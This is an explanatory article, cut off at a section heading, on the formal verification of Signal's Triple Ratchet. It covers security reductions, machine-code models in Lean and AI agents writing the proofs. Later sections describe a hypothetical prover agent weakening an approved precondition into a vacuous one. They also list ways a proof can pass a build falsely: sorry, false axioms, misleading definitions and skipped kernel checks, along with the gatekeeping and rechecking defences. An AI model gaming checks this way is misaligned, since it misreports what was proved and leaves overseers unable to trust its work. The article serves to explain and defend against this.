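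For authenticity, the attacker wins if Bob's simulated phone accepts as Alice's a message that her phone never sent. The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning, because random guessing would almost never succeed.

### Reductions

Cryptographers cannot examine every program an attacker might write, so they use a reduction, a method for turning any program that breaks the protocol into one that breaks a primitive. If no fast program can break the primitives, none can break the protocol.

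The simple protocol from the symbolic example shows how this works. Assume that Diffie-Hellman is secure in the following sense. Given two public keys and a third value, no fast program can tell much better than by guessing whether the third value is the Diffie-Hellman value of the two keys or a random value.

Suppose program A is good at the confidentiality game against the protocol. A second program, B, receives the two public keys and the mystery value. B acts as A's challenger, giving the two public keys to Alice and Bob and deriving the message key from the mystery value. If that value is the true Diffie-Hellman value, A is playing the real game. If it is random, A is playing a changed game in which the phones start from a random secret.

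B then checks whether A wins. If A wins more often in the real game than in the changed one, B can use A's results to help tell the two kinds of value apart. We assumed that no fast program can do this well, so A must win almost equally often in both games. The difference between A's two winning rates is at most B's advantage against Diffie-Hellman.

The proof continues from the changed game in the same way. It replaces the output of the key derivation function with a random key, and then the encrypted message with an encryption of zeros. Each replacement changes A's chance of winning by at most the advantage of some program against that primitive. In the last game, A sees nothing that depends on the coin, so its chance is exactly one half. Adding up the differences gives a bound for the real game, which has this general form:

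Adv<sub>protocol</sub>(A) ≤ n<sub>1</sub> · Adv<sub>1</sub>(B<sub>1</sub>) + n<sub>2</sub> · Adv<sub>2</sub>(B<sub>2</sub>) + …

Each primitive has one term. For the first primitive, the reduction builds a program B<sub>1</sub> from A. Adv<sub>1</sub>(B<sub>1</sub>) is that program's advantage against the primitive, and n<sub>1</sub> is the number of times the sessions use the primitive. Each program the reduction builds takes about as long to run as A. The exact factors vary from proof to proof.

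The following numbers are invented to illustrate the inequality and do not come from DeepMind's proofs.

| Primitive | Number of uses | Assumed advantage per use | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie-Hellman | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>−24</sup> | 10<sup>−18</sup> |
| Key derivation function | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>−30</sup> | 10<sup>−21</sup> |
| Encryption | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>−30</sup> | 10<sup>−21</sup> |

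The products add up to 1.002 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, so the attacker's advantage against the protocol is at most about one in a billion billion. Nearly all of that bound comes from Diffie-Hellman, the weakest primitive in this example.

If someone discovered a flaw in the encryption that raised the advantage per use to 10<sup>−9</sup>, the product in the last row would become 1. An advantage in this game can never exceed 0.5, so the bound would no longer rule anything out. The inequality would still be true, but it is useful only if the numbers on the right are small, and that is an assumption.

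Proofs of this kind are easy to get wrong on paper. A proof for a protocol like Signal's needs many replacements, and each must remain valid no matter which keys the attacker steals or when. Antipov reports that DeepMind's team found 15 gaps and errors in earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, though none of them were in Signal's code.

### What the computational theorems cover

The computational theorems treat PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet together. The ratchets start from the key that the PQXDH handshake produces, so a proof about the ratchets alone would have to assume that this key is secret and random. A separate proof would still be needed to show that the handshake delivers such a key.

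In the table for the six-message chat, these theorems concern the column for an attacker with an ordinary computer, including the secrecy of messages 1 to 3 after the theft and the recovery at message 6.

They do not extend to the quantum column, because a quantum computer could recognise a Diffie-Hellman value almost every time. With the invented numbers, this would raise the advantage in the first row from 10<sup>−24</sup> to nearly 1, and multiplying that by a million uses makes the bound useless. A useful bound against quantum attackers would have to rely on ML-KEM instead. For the messages after the handshake, that means relying on SPQR, the post-quantum half of the Triple Ratchet.

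The project proved less than that about SPQR. According to anoni.net, the proof shows only that the Triple Ratchet as a whole is no weaker than the older Double Ratchet. This means that an attacker who could break the Triple Ratchet could also break the Double Ratchet, even if SPQR added no security. The result is still useful because a new component can weaken a system that was secure without it.

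But the project did not prove that SPQR achieves its purpose of recovering from a theft even when the attacker has a quantum computer. That claim still depends on other analysis of the design.

### Why the quantum result is weaker

The theorem about quantum attackers covers only the handshake, while the computational theorems also cover the messages. It is also a weaker kind of theorem because it assumes a symbolic attacker, who can use only the rules in the model, whereas a real attacker can run any computation on the bits.

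The one-time pad is a textbook example of the difference. Suppose a phone breaks the rules by encrypting two messages with the same key, 0110.

| | Message | Encrypted with 0110 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1100 | 1010 |
| Second | 0101 | 0011 |

An attacker who combines the two encrypted messages with exclusive or gets 1001. The key cancels out, so combining the two original messages in the same way also gives 1001. If the attacker knows or guesses the first message, they can combine it with 1001 to get the second message, 0101, without needing the key.

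The same attacker would fail in the symbolic model above, because rule D lets an attacker decrypt a message only with its key. Researchers using that model could therefore prove the second message secret. They can add rules for exclusive or, which some symbolic tools already include, but they can only add rules for weaknesses they know about.

The symbolic model also cannot represent partial knowledge of a key. An attacker who learned 200 of the 256 bits in Signal's session key SK could find the other 56 by trying every possibility on specialised hardware. In the symbolic model, the attacker either has the term SK or does not, and 200 of its bits do not count as a term. Anoni.net likewise notes that a symbolic model does not show how well the actual bytes are protected. Because the model ignores individual bits, a symbolic proof gives no probability that an attack will succeed, and the proof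 would be the same if the keys were only eight bits long.

For some kinds of protocol, a symbolic proof does imply a computational one. Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway published an early theorem of this kind in 2000, for encrypted messages and an attacker who only listens. Such theorems have conditions that someone has to check for each protocol. A direct computational proof against quantum attackers is also possible, but some standard techniques fail. For example, some reductions save the attacker's program partway through and run it several times from there, which can fail for a quantum attacker because quantum physics doesn't allow an unknown quantum state to be copied.

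Only the symbolic theorems, including the one about quantum attackers, assume "perfect cryptography". The computational theorems assume that each primitive has certain stated properties and that an attacker's advantage against it is small. VPNLab's summary, that the proofs assume the building blocks to be sound, covers both kinds of assumption without distinguishing them. If cryptographers found a slight weakness in a primitive, they could put the attacker's new advantage into a computational bound and see how much security remains. They could not do this with the symbolic theorems, because the symbolic model does not allow for slight weaknesses.

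## From the theorems to the compiled machine code

DeepMind's project had to show that one compiled program carries out the Triple Ratchet, because a theorem about the protocol does not show that any particular machine code implements it. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

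### The verified program

The program is the harness, libsignal-cli, compiled for Linux on AArch64 together with libsignal 0.105.4 and spqr, Signal's library for the post-quantum half of the Triple Ratchet. Antipov reports 560 kilobytes of code, which is 140,000 instructions because every AArch64 instruction is four bytes long.

It would be awkward to state a theorem about conversations for a library alone, because the program that calls the library decides which functions run, in what order and on what data. Libsignal also relies on its caller to save the updated session after each message and pass it back for the next one. If a caller passed in the same old session twice, libsignal could derive the same message key for two different messages. The Signal app stores sessions in its own database. In the verified program, the harness stores them, so a theorem can describe a whole program with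 definite inputs and outputs.

"Unmodified" refers to the library, libsignal, which the researchers did not rewrite in a simpler style or in a language designed for proofs. The harness is new code that takes the place of the Signal app with its screens, notifications and chat history. The result does not cover functions that the harness never calls, such as those for group chats.

A small harness also contains less code that could interfere with libsignal. All the code in a running program shares the same memory. In a phone app, libsignal shares it with code for pictures, calls and many other features, and a bug in any of that code could overwrite a key.

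### A mathematical model of the processor

A proof about instructions needs an exact definition of what each instruction does. Machine-code semantics provides one in the form of a state and a set of rules. The state contains everything that an instruction can read or change. On AArch64, it includes:

- 31 general-purpose registers, X0 to X30, each of which holds 64 bits
- the program counter, PC, which holds the address of the next instruction
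- four flags, which are single bits that record facts about an earlier result, such as whether it was zero
- memory, which holds one byte at each address

A full model also has a stack pointer and separate registers for vector arithmetic. *Bignum-Lean*, an unrelated project that is moving a verified library for arithmetic on very large numbers into Lean, likewise describes an Arm processor by its registers, flags and memory.

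Each instruction has a rule that turns one state into the next. The instruction ADD X0, X0, X1 puts the sum of X0 and X1 into X0, increases PC by 4 and leaves everything else as it was. Because the sum has to fit into 64 bits, the exact rule for X0 is:

X0<sub>new</sub> = (X0 + X1) mod 2<sup>64</sup>

Suppose X0 holds 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the largest value that fits, and X1 holds 1. The true sum is 2<sup>64</sup>, which in binary is a 1 followed by 64 zeros. The register has room only for the zeros, so the result is 0.

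The rule also has to describe the rest of the state correctly. ADD leaves the flags unchanged, while a variant called ADDS computes the same sum and also updates the flags. In this example, ADDS would set the zero and carry flags, which could make a later instruction jump to a different part of the program. A model that confused the two instructions would get every sum right but could still predict the wrong jump.

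A minimal textbook model in Lean, far smaller than DeepMind's and without flags, looks like this:

```lean
structure State where
  reg : Fin 31 → BitVec 64
  pc  : BitVec 64
  mem : BitVec 64 → BitVec 8

def add (s : State) (d n m : Fin 31) : State :=
  { s with
    reg := fun i => if i = d then s.reg n + s.reg m else s.reg i,
    pc  := s.pc + 4 }

example : (18446744073709551615 : BitVec 64) + 1 = 0 := by rfl
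```

- `BitVec 64` is the type of 64-bit values, and `Fin 31` is the type of whole numbers from 0 to 30, which here serve as register numbers.
- `mem` assigns an 8-bit value, a byte, to every 64-bit address.
- `add` is the rule for the instruction. It takes a state `s`, the number `d` of the register that receives the sum, and the numbers `n` and `m` of the registers to add.
- `{ s with … }` copies the old state and changes only the listed parts, so memory stays the same.
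- `example` is a theorem without a name. It states that 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 plus 1 gives 0.

Running a program in such a model means starting from a state whose memory contains the bytes of the executable file, then applying one rule after another, without using any Rust code. At each step, the model decodes the four bytes at address PC into an instruction. For example, the hexadecimal number 8B010000 encodes ADD X0, X0, X1.

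DeepMind's model of machine code takes up about 8,000 of the project's 26,000 trusted lines, according to anoni.net, and the rest are specifications and definitions. Researchers can write such a model by hand or derive it mechanically from Arm's published formal description. Berger and colleagues compared the two methods while building arm-tv, a tool that checks compiler output. *LNSym*, another model of Arm code in Lean, comes with tests that can run on a real Arm machine.

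### Preconditions and postconditions

With rules for single instructions, one can prove facts about sequences. Here is a textbook function in Rust, unrelated to libsignal, that finds the midpoint of two numbers:

```rust
fn midpoint(a: u64, b: u64) -> u64 {
    (a + b) / 2
}
```

The type `u64` covers the whole numbers from 0 to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. By convention, the caller puts *a* into X0 and *b* into X1 and expects the answer in X0. An optimising compiler could translate the calculation into two instructions:

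1. ADD X0, X0, X1 adds the two numbers.
2. LSR X0, X0, #1 shifts every bit one place to the right, which halves the number and drops any remainder.

If the first instruction is at address *p*, the rules give these states:

| Moment | X0 | X1 | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | *a* | *b* | *p* |
| After ADD | (*a* + *b*) mod 2<sup>64</sup> | *b* | *p* + 4 |
| After LSR | half of (*a* + *b*) mod 2<sup>64</sup>, rounded down | *b* | *p* + 8 |

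The programmer wanted half of *a* + *b*, and the "mod 2<sup>64</sup>" in the last row gets in the way. If *a* is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 and *b* is 1, the sequence returns 0, although the midpoint is 2<sup>63</sup>. A true theorem about these instructions therefore needs a condition on the inputs. In the method that Tony Hoare introduced, a theorem about a piece of code has a precondition, which must hold before the code runs, and a postcondition, which then holds afterwards:

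- **Precondition:** X0 = *a*, X1 = *b*, PC = *p*, and *a* + *b* < 2<sup>64</sup>.
- **Postcondition:** X0 is half of *a* + *b*, rounded down, PC = *p* + 8, and nothing else has changed.

The proof follows the table. Under the precondition, the sum is already smaller than 2<sup>64</sup>, so "mod 2<sup>64</sup>" has no effect.

Someone now has to prove that the precondition holds whenever the program reaches address *p*. Suppose the code just before *p* rejects any number of 2<sup>63</sup> or more. The sum of two smaller numbers is at most 2<sup>64</sup> − 2, so the precondition follows from the earlier code's postcondition. A proof about the code after these instructions can use the fact that X0 holds the midpoint, without referring to ADD or LSR. In this way, theorems about a few instructions combine into theorems about functions, and those combine into a theorem about a program.

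The number of times a loop repeats can depend on the input, so a proof about a loop relies on a statement that holds after every round. For a loop that copies a 32-byte key one byte per round, the statement is that after *i* rounds, the first *i* bytes of the copy match the key. This holds at the start, when *i* is 0 and there is nothing to match. If it holds after *i* rounds, the next round copies one more byte, so it holds again. After 32 rounds, the whole key has been copied. The same argument works for a message of any length, so a proof about 140,000 instructions can cover runs of more than 140,000 steps.

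The words "nothing else has changed" matter a great deal in a program that handles secrets, because a single write to the wrong address could replace a chain key with bytes that an attacker chose. The processor treats memory as one long row of bytes, with no marks to show where a key ends and a message begins. Rust normally prevents such writes, but programmers can switch off some of its protections in blocks marked `unsafe`. A proof about the machine code doesn't rely on Rust's protections, so it has to account for the address of every write that could affect the result.

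### The links between a security theorem and an instruction

A postcondition describes a single run, so it is poorly suited to expressing secrecy. The confidentiality game involves two possible runs, one for each of the attacker's messages, and the attacker wins by telling them apart. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues develop a way to compare runs directly at the level of instructions, for properties such as a running time that does not depend on secrets. They say that even ordinary verification against a realistic machine model is challenging.

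A chain of proofs can keep the comparison away from the instructions by placing a specification of the program's behaviour between them and the security theorem. If S is that specification, the argument has this form:

1. If Alice's and Bob's programs both behave as S describes, the attacker does not learn the message.
2. The compiled program behaves as S describes.
3. So if Alice and Bob both use the compiled program, the attacker does not learn the message.

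The proof of statement 1 uses games or symbolic rules and does not involve registers, while the proof of statement 2 uses preconditions and postconditions and does not involve an attacker's chance of success. The conclusion depends on the programs at both ends of the conversation, because a flawed program on Bob's phone could reveal what Alice's program had encrypted correctly.

One message sent through the symmetric-key ratchet can illustrate each link. The statements below are textbook versions that leave out the post-quantum ratchet. Press reports do not reproduce the project's own statements.

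#### The security theorem

The top statement, and the guarantee users care about, is that this message has forward secrecy. The theorem relies on a description of what Alice's program keeps and sends, which comes from the level below. In particular, the program must have replaced the old chain key by the time of the theft, and its packets must not have revealed the key.

#### The specification of the program

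The specification describes each action as a function. It takes the stored session and an input, and gives an output and a new session. When Alice sends the message *m*, the relevant part of her session is the chain key CK and the number *n* of the next message:

MK = HMAC(CK, 1)  
Output: *n* and Enc(MK, *m*)  
New session: HMAC(CK, 2) and *n* + 1

Enc stands for encryption. The new session contains neither CK nor MK, as the forward-secrecy theorem requires. A thief may still find a copy of CK that the compiled code left elsewhere in memory, such as in space that a finished function no longer uses. Anoni.net reports that other secrets in memory are outside the project's scope.

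The specification also has to cover inputs that no program following the protocol would send, since the attacker controls the network. For example, if a packet fails its authentication check, the program must reject it and keep the old session. Otherwise an attacker could damage a session with random bytes.

A vague specification would break the argument, even if the program were proved to satisfy it. For example, a specification might require 16 bytes of padding in every packet without fixing their values. A program could then fill the padding with part of its chain key, giving the attacker half of a 32-byte key in every packet, and still satisfy the specification. The specification can rule this out by defining every byte of output as a function of the session, the input and fresh random numbers.

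The specification is a short mathematical description of a program's behavior. The level below establishes that a real program behaves this way, so the security theorem can refer to the specification instead of 140,000 instructions.

#### The binary-level guarantees

Chaudhuri and colleagues use "binary-level guarantees" for what their proofs establish about the compiled harness, where "binary" means a compiled program. In general, such a guarantee is that if the processor runs the program's instructions on any input, starting from any state in which memory represents a session, the output is the one in the specification and memory ends up representing the new session.

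The word "represents" needs its own definition. In the specification, a session is a record with named parts. In memory, it is a series of bytes. The definition might be that CK is the 32 bytes starting at a certain address and *n* is the four bytes after them. The specification's *n* is a whole number that can grow without limit, but four bytes can only hold values up to 4,294,967,295. One more message would reset the stored number to 0, and the program would no longer match the specification. The proof must either show that the program stops before then or add a precondition that limits the number of messages.

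A theorem about a whole program must also state what may happen when a run fails. Leip describes such a theorem for a program on x86, the processor type in most PCs. It covers each run from when Linux starts the program until the program exits. Every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way. A run may crash during start-up, but the theorem still limits what the program may have output by then. Such a limit is enough for secrecy, because a program that stops early has not sent anything it shouldn't have. None of the properties that press reports list for Signal guarantees message delivery, which no program could guarantee against an attacker who can block the network.

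According to anoni.net, DeepMind's machine-code theorems apply only if each party uses a single device, and they cover the compiled program except for the underlying cryptographic functions. The single-device condition excludes the common situation where Bob has linked a laptop to his account, and Alice's phone encrypts each message once for his phone and once for his laptop, in separate sessions.

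The guarantees rely on the level below for the effect of each instruction. They provide the level above with a program that meets its specification, so the security theorem applies to code that can run.

#### The model of the processor

Without the machine-code semantics, the program would be just a file of numbers, and nobody could prove anything about its output. The chain of proofs ends at this model of the chip, whose rules are definitions. Lean can check what follows from those rules, but not whether a physical chip obeys them.

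#### An extra step for the symbolic theorems

The symbolic theorems need another connection, because their messages are terms such as enc(*k*, *m*), while the program handles bytes. A common textbook solution is to record every call to a primitive. When the program encrypts the bytes that stand for *m* under the bytes that stand for *k*, the result is recorded as standing for enc(*k*, *m*). This works only if two different terms never produce the same bytes, which is part of assuming that the primitives are perfect. Earlier researchers also connected protocol properties to machine code. For example, Nasrabadi (2025) did so with CryptoBap, a framework for Arm and RISC-V processors.

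Press reports do not describe how DeepMind made this connection. The test with the two old bugs is good evidence that it exists, because both bugs were in the code and, as EconoTimes reports, each broke a symbolic theorem. The bugs did not change Signal's design, so a proof that covered only the design would have held with or without them.

### Calls to primitives

The chain has a deliberate gap where libsignal calls a cryptographic primitive such as HMAC. Anoni.net reports that these primitives have specifications of how they should behave but no proofs of their own. Press reports do not say whether the 140,000 instructions include the primitives' code.

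The usual way to use such a specification is to treat the whole call as one large instruction. When the program reaches a call to HMAC, the proof does not follow it into the function. It applies a rule instead, which for a textbook version would be:

- **Precondition:** three registers hold the addresses of a key, an input and 32 bytes of free space.
- **Postcondition:** the free space now holds HMAC(key, input), the program continues after the call, and the rest of its data has not changed.

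The proof then continues from the state that the rule describes. The rule for an instruction like ADD describes hardware, but the rule for HMAC is an assumption about software that could contain mistakes.

Each primitive therefore comes with two assumptions that can fail separately. For HMAC, the security theorem assumes that the mathematical function is hard to break, and the binary-level guarantees assume that the code computes that function. Advances in cryptanalysis could break HMAC even if the code is correct, and a programming mistake could make the code compute the wrong function without any weakness in HMAC itself.

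Suppose a bug made the HMAC code ignore its second input. The results for the constants 1 and 2 would be the same, so each message key would equal the next chain key. In a Double Ratchet without the post-quantum ratchet, someone who stole the current chain key would also have the key to the message just before it, and forward secrecy would fail for that message. Alice and Bob would notice nothing, because both their programs would make the same mistake and could still decrypt each other's messages. The proofs would remain valid, since they use only the assumed rule. Developers would probably catch a bug this crude with the sample inputs and outputs that standards bodies publish for testing primitives, but a mistake that affects only a few rare inputs could pass those tests.

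The project did not verify the key-generation code either. The security theorems require private keys that an attacker cannot predict, so applying them to the compiled program also means assuming that it generates such keys.

### Why the compiler can be wrong

The proofs don't depend on the Rust compiler being correct, because they start from the bytes of the executable file. If the compiler had translated a line of Rust incorrectly, the faulty instructions would be in the file, and the agents would have had to prove the guarantees for those instructions. They could have done so only if the mistake broke none of the guarantees.

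The midpoint function shows how such a mistake would make a proof fail. AArch64 has another right-shift instruction, ASR, which preserves the top bit so that negative numbers stay negative. Suppose a faulty compiler chose ASR instead of LSR. Both instructions give the same result whenever the sum is below 2<sup>63</sup>, so tests with everyday numbers would pass. But if *a* and *b* are both 2<sup>62</sup>, the sum is exactly 2<sup>63</sup> and its top bit is 1. ASR keeps that bit and returns three times the correct answer. The postcondition is false for these inputs, so nobody could prove it, even though the Rust source is unchanged.

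Compilers do make such mistakes. The standard Rust compiler leaves the final translation into machine code to LLVM, a set of compiler components that many languages share. Berger and colleagues used arm-tv to find 45 previously unknown bugs in the part of LLVM that produces AArch64 code. Each bug could make LLVM turn correct input into instructions that did something else. LLVM's developers have since fixed most of them. A proof about libsignal's Rust source code would have had to assume that no such bug affected the library, although these findings don't imply that one did.

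Verifying machine code also requires fewer mathematical models, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Proofs about source code need a separate model of each programming language, but proofs about compiled programs can share one model of the processor, whatever language the programs were written in. The processor model is presumably simpler than a model of a language like Rust.

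There are other ways to avoid having to trust the compiler. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, first proved their theorems about its C source code. Colias Group (2025) compares two ways of extending such proofs to the binary. One is to use CompCert, a C compiler with its own proof of correctness. But CompCert produces slower programs than GCC, seL4's compiler, and its proof uses a different logic and a different definition of C, so it is not compatible with seL4's proofs. The other is translation validation, which leaves GCC unchanged and proves that the output of one particular compilation matches the source.

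Either method lets people do the hard reasoning about source code, which is far easier to follow than machine code. A compiler discards variable names and types, merges functions and rearranges calculations for speed. Someone who works directly on the binary has to recover much of that structure. Leip says that individual proofs are larger at this level but rule out more bugs. The extra length has usually been a strong reason for human provers to stay with source code, but it matters less if AI agents write the proofs.

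Proofs about binaries avoid the need to trust the compiler, but Keles notes that they also depend on a model of how Linux treats a running program. A program's instructions cannot read a packet or write a file on their own, so it relies on Linux to do so. Leip's theorem, for instance, assumes that Linux grants the program's requests for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

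### A result about one binary

The proofs are about particular bytes, so they apply only to one compiled file. The same source code can produce programs that behave differently. In an optimised build, Rust by default lets the addition in the midpoint function overflow, as in the two-instruction version. In a debug build, which developers use for testing, the compiler adds instructions that check for overflow and stop the program if it occurs. The inputs 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 and 1 give 0 in the optimised build and an error message in the debug build, so a theorem describing what one build does with these inputs would be false for the other.

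The processor and the libraries also make a difference. On the x86 machine that Leip's team used, the standard C library compared two strings with a 316-instruction routine that relied on features of that processor. The same function in a smaller C library, compiled for a RISC-V processor, has 14 instructions.

An update to libsignal has a similar effect. Adding one instruction near the start of a program can move thousands of later ones to new addresses, and jumps between distant parts then need new encodings. Many theorems about individual functions may need only small changes, but someone has to adapt the proofs to the new file and recheck them with Lean's kernel.

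The results are harder to extend to the phone apps than to a new version of the harness. VPNLab reports that Chaudhuri and colleagues expect the results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. Even then, the compiled instructions will differ, because the apps run on Android and iOS, while the verified binary is a command-line program for Linux. Applying the results to an app therefore means relying on the shared source code and trusting the compiler again.

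## How AI agents wrote the proofs and how Lean checked them

Writing the proofs about these 140,000 instructions by hand would probably have taken years. Antipov reports that five people ran the Signal project. They set the security goals and approved the specifications, and AI agents wrote the proofs.

### From specification to accepted proof

Chaudhuri and colleagues write that in AlphaProof Code, an agent drafts specifications in Lean under human guidance, and a team of prover agents then searches for proofs autonomously. The final stage, which the paper calls gatekeeping, accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. According to Antipov, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both helped prepare the specifications, and the provers were Gemini agents.

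The midpoint function from the previous section can illustrate these stages, though it is a textbook example and not the project's code. The specification agent might draft this theorem, and a prover agent might add the last line:

```lean
theorem midpoint_ok (a b : Nat) (h : a + b < 2^64) :
    (a + b) % 2^64 / 2 = (a + b) / 2 := by
  rw [Nat.mod_eq_of_lt h]
```

- `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards, and `%` gives the remainder after a division.
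- `h` is the precondition that the sum fits into 64 bits.
- The left side of the equation is what the two machine instructions compute, and the right side is what the programmer wanted.
- `rw` rewrites the left side with a fact from Lean's library: a number smaller than 2<sup>64</sup> is its own remainder after division by 2<sup>64</sup>.

The person who approves the specification has to read everything before `:= by` and can ignore the rest.

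If a prover agent got stuck and changed the precondition to `a + b < 0`, the new theorem would be true but cover no inputs, because two non-negative whole numbers can't have a negative sum. The kernel would still accept a proof of it. A gatekeeper prevents this by letting the agent change only the proof, not the approved statement.

Lean also helps agents find proofs. When a step fails, Lean reports where it failed and what is left to prove, and an agent can use that message to try something else. Agents can also split a large theorem into smaller ones, called lemmas, and work on several at once. AI provers commonly work this way, but press reports do not describe how DeepMind's agents divided up the Signal proof.

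### Lines, weeks and people

The proof is about 6.5 million lines long, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues. The text of DeepMind's blog post, which Schneier quotes, gives "over six million", while the search-engine description of Kohli and Chaudhuri's page gives "over three million". Perhaps someone wrote the description before the agents had finished. The paper's figure is the most precise, and the press has generally used it.

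The proof has about 46 lines for each machine instruction, partly because a formal proof cannot skip steps that seem obvious. For every write to memory, for instance, it must show that the rest of the session stays the same. Agents also have little reason to be brief, so the number of lines is a poor measure of how hard the theorems were to prove.

The project took five people four weeks, or 20 person-weeks. The first verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel, in 2009, took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, including the tools and libraries the researchers had to build. The two projects proved different things, and press reports do not give the time DeepMind spent building AlphaProof Code beforehand. But the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully, and the agents must account for most of the rest.

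### Proofs that nobody reads

Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, asked there who was going to read the whole proof. He compared it with a paperback of about 10,000 lines. At that length, the proof's 6.5 million lines would fill 650 paperbacks.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made this objection in 1979, when they argued against formal verification of programs. They said people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read a proof, criticise it, simplify it, use it in their own work and find errors along the way. Nobody, they argued, would do this for a long and tedious proof about a program. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) renew the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise*, in response to OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts. They call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics, arguing that human attention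 is scarce and unread proofs add nothing to human understanding.

Their argument applies better to mathematics than to Signal. Mathematicians read proofs both to find errors and to learn ideas they can use elsewhere, and the kernel can replace only the first kind of reading. But Signal users need the theorem to be true, and few people would learn much from a proof that a particular instruction leaves a chain key unchanged.

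Human reading is also less reliable than the argument implies. DeepMind's team found 15 gaps and errors in earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet that was written for people to read.

DeMillo and Lipton do have a point about specifications, which they list among the fatal weaknesses of automated proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is at least 3. The post gives a two-line Lean version that compiles and looks right, but is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

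People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. If a definition of forward secrecy accidentally covered only attackers who steal nothing, the agents would have had less to prove and Lean would have reported no problem.

Reading the statement includes reading every definition it depends on, which can take much longer than reading the theorem. Xena gives the example of a recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all these definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that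 the AI had proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

For Signal, a successful proof is weaker evidence of that kind, because many mistakes in a security definition would leave the theorem true but less useful. The test with the two old bugs is better evidence, because the symbolic theorems were strong enough to exclude both.

AI models still make errors when they translate mathematics into Lean. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) tested systems on research-level theorems and proofs, and counted a translation as correct only if it kept the original meaning. The coding agent Claude Code succeeded on 41.9% of them, and on 79.8% with Ganesh's tool. Translating Signal's security goals is a different task, but these results are a good reason to have people review every specification, as DeepMind did. The trusted part of the project is 26,000 lines long.

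### How a successful build can mislead

Building a Lean project means having Lean process all its files. If the build finishes without an error, people often call the result "verified in Lean". Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* uses seven tiny files, all of which build successfully, to show why that can be a mistake. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, one appears to prove that 1 is a prime number, and only the seventh really proves what it appears to prove. The textbook examples below show four ways to get such a misleading result.

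#### An unfinished proof

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for any missing proof:

```lean
theorem unfinished : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry
```

An agent can legitimately use the `sorry` placeholder to postpone proving a lemma until it knows whether the lemma would help prove the main theorem. Lean prints a warning for each `sorry`, but the build still succeeds, and a warning is easy to overlook in a project with millions of lines.

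#### An added axiom

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one:

```lean
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem from_axiom : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
```

A bad axiom can look much more reasonable than this one. In a proof about a messaging protocol, someone might add the axiom that HMAC, the keyed hash function in Signal's ratchets, never gives the same result for two different inputs. This is false because HMAC turns inputs of any length into results of a fixed length, so some inputs must share a result, even though nobody expects to find two of them in practice. A false axiom like this can be used to prove anything, including that a protocol with no encryption keeps its messages secret.

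The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. It also shows any use of `sorry`, because Lean treats `sorry` internally as an axiom called `sorryAx`. Most ordinary proofs use at most three standard axioms, so anything else in the list needs an explanation.

The kernel accepts both tricks because it checks that a proof follows from the axioms, and both proofs do. A gatekeeper that ran only the kernel, without restricting which axioms a proof may use, would therefore accept them too.

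#### A misleading definition

Suppose someone wants to define secrecy for a cipher that encrypts one bit with a one-bit key. A simple version is that any encrypted bit could have come from either message. In other words, for all messages *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> and every key *k*, some key *k′* encrypts *m*<sub>2</sub> to the same bit that *k* gives for *m*<sub>1</sub>. This file contains a slip:

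```lean
def Secret (enc : Bool → Bool → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ m k : Bool, ∃ k' : Bool, enc m k' = enc m k

theorem plain_text_is_secret : Secret (fun m _ => m) :=
  fun _ k => ⟨k, rfl⟩
```

- `enc` is the cipher, a function from a message bit and a key bit to an encrypted bit.
- `∀` means "for all" and `∃` means "there is".
- `fun m _ => m` is a "cipher" that ignores its key and returns the message unchanged.
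- The last line is the proof. It picks *k* itself as *k′*, which makes the two sides equal.

The definition mistakenly uses the same message *m* on both sides instead of two different ones, so every cipher satisfies it, including one that does not encrypt. The theorem is true and uses no suspicious axiom, and any correct kernel will accept it. If the definition used two messages, the proof would fail, because no key makes this cipher turn "false" into "true".

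Three of Sonny's seven files are in this group. They passed every automated check, including one by Nanoda, a separate kernel, and only a person who read the statements and definitions could catch them.

A related problem is that a proof can be correct but prove a different theorem from the one readers assume. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI manuscripts that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

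#### A skipped kernel check

Lean has a debugging option, `debug.skipKernelTC`, that stores a theorem without sending its proof to the kernel. With this option on, the build can succeed even if a faulty or malicious tactic produces an invalid proof. The theorem's list of axioms may also look normal, because an invalid proof need not use any axioms.

The remedy is a separate tool called lean4checker, which reads the stored proofs from the finished build and runs the kernel on them again, whatever options the original files had set. The file in Sonny's collection that skipped the kernel built without errors, and only this kind of rechecking exposed it.

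#### Checks for proofs by AI

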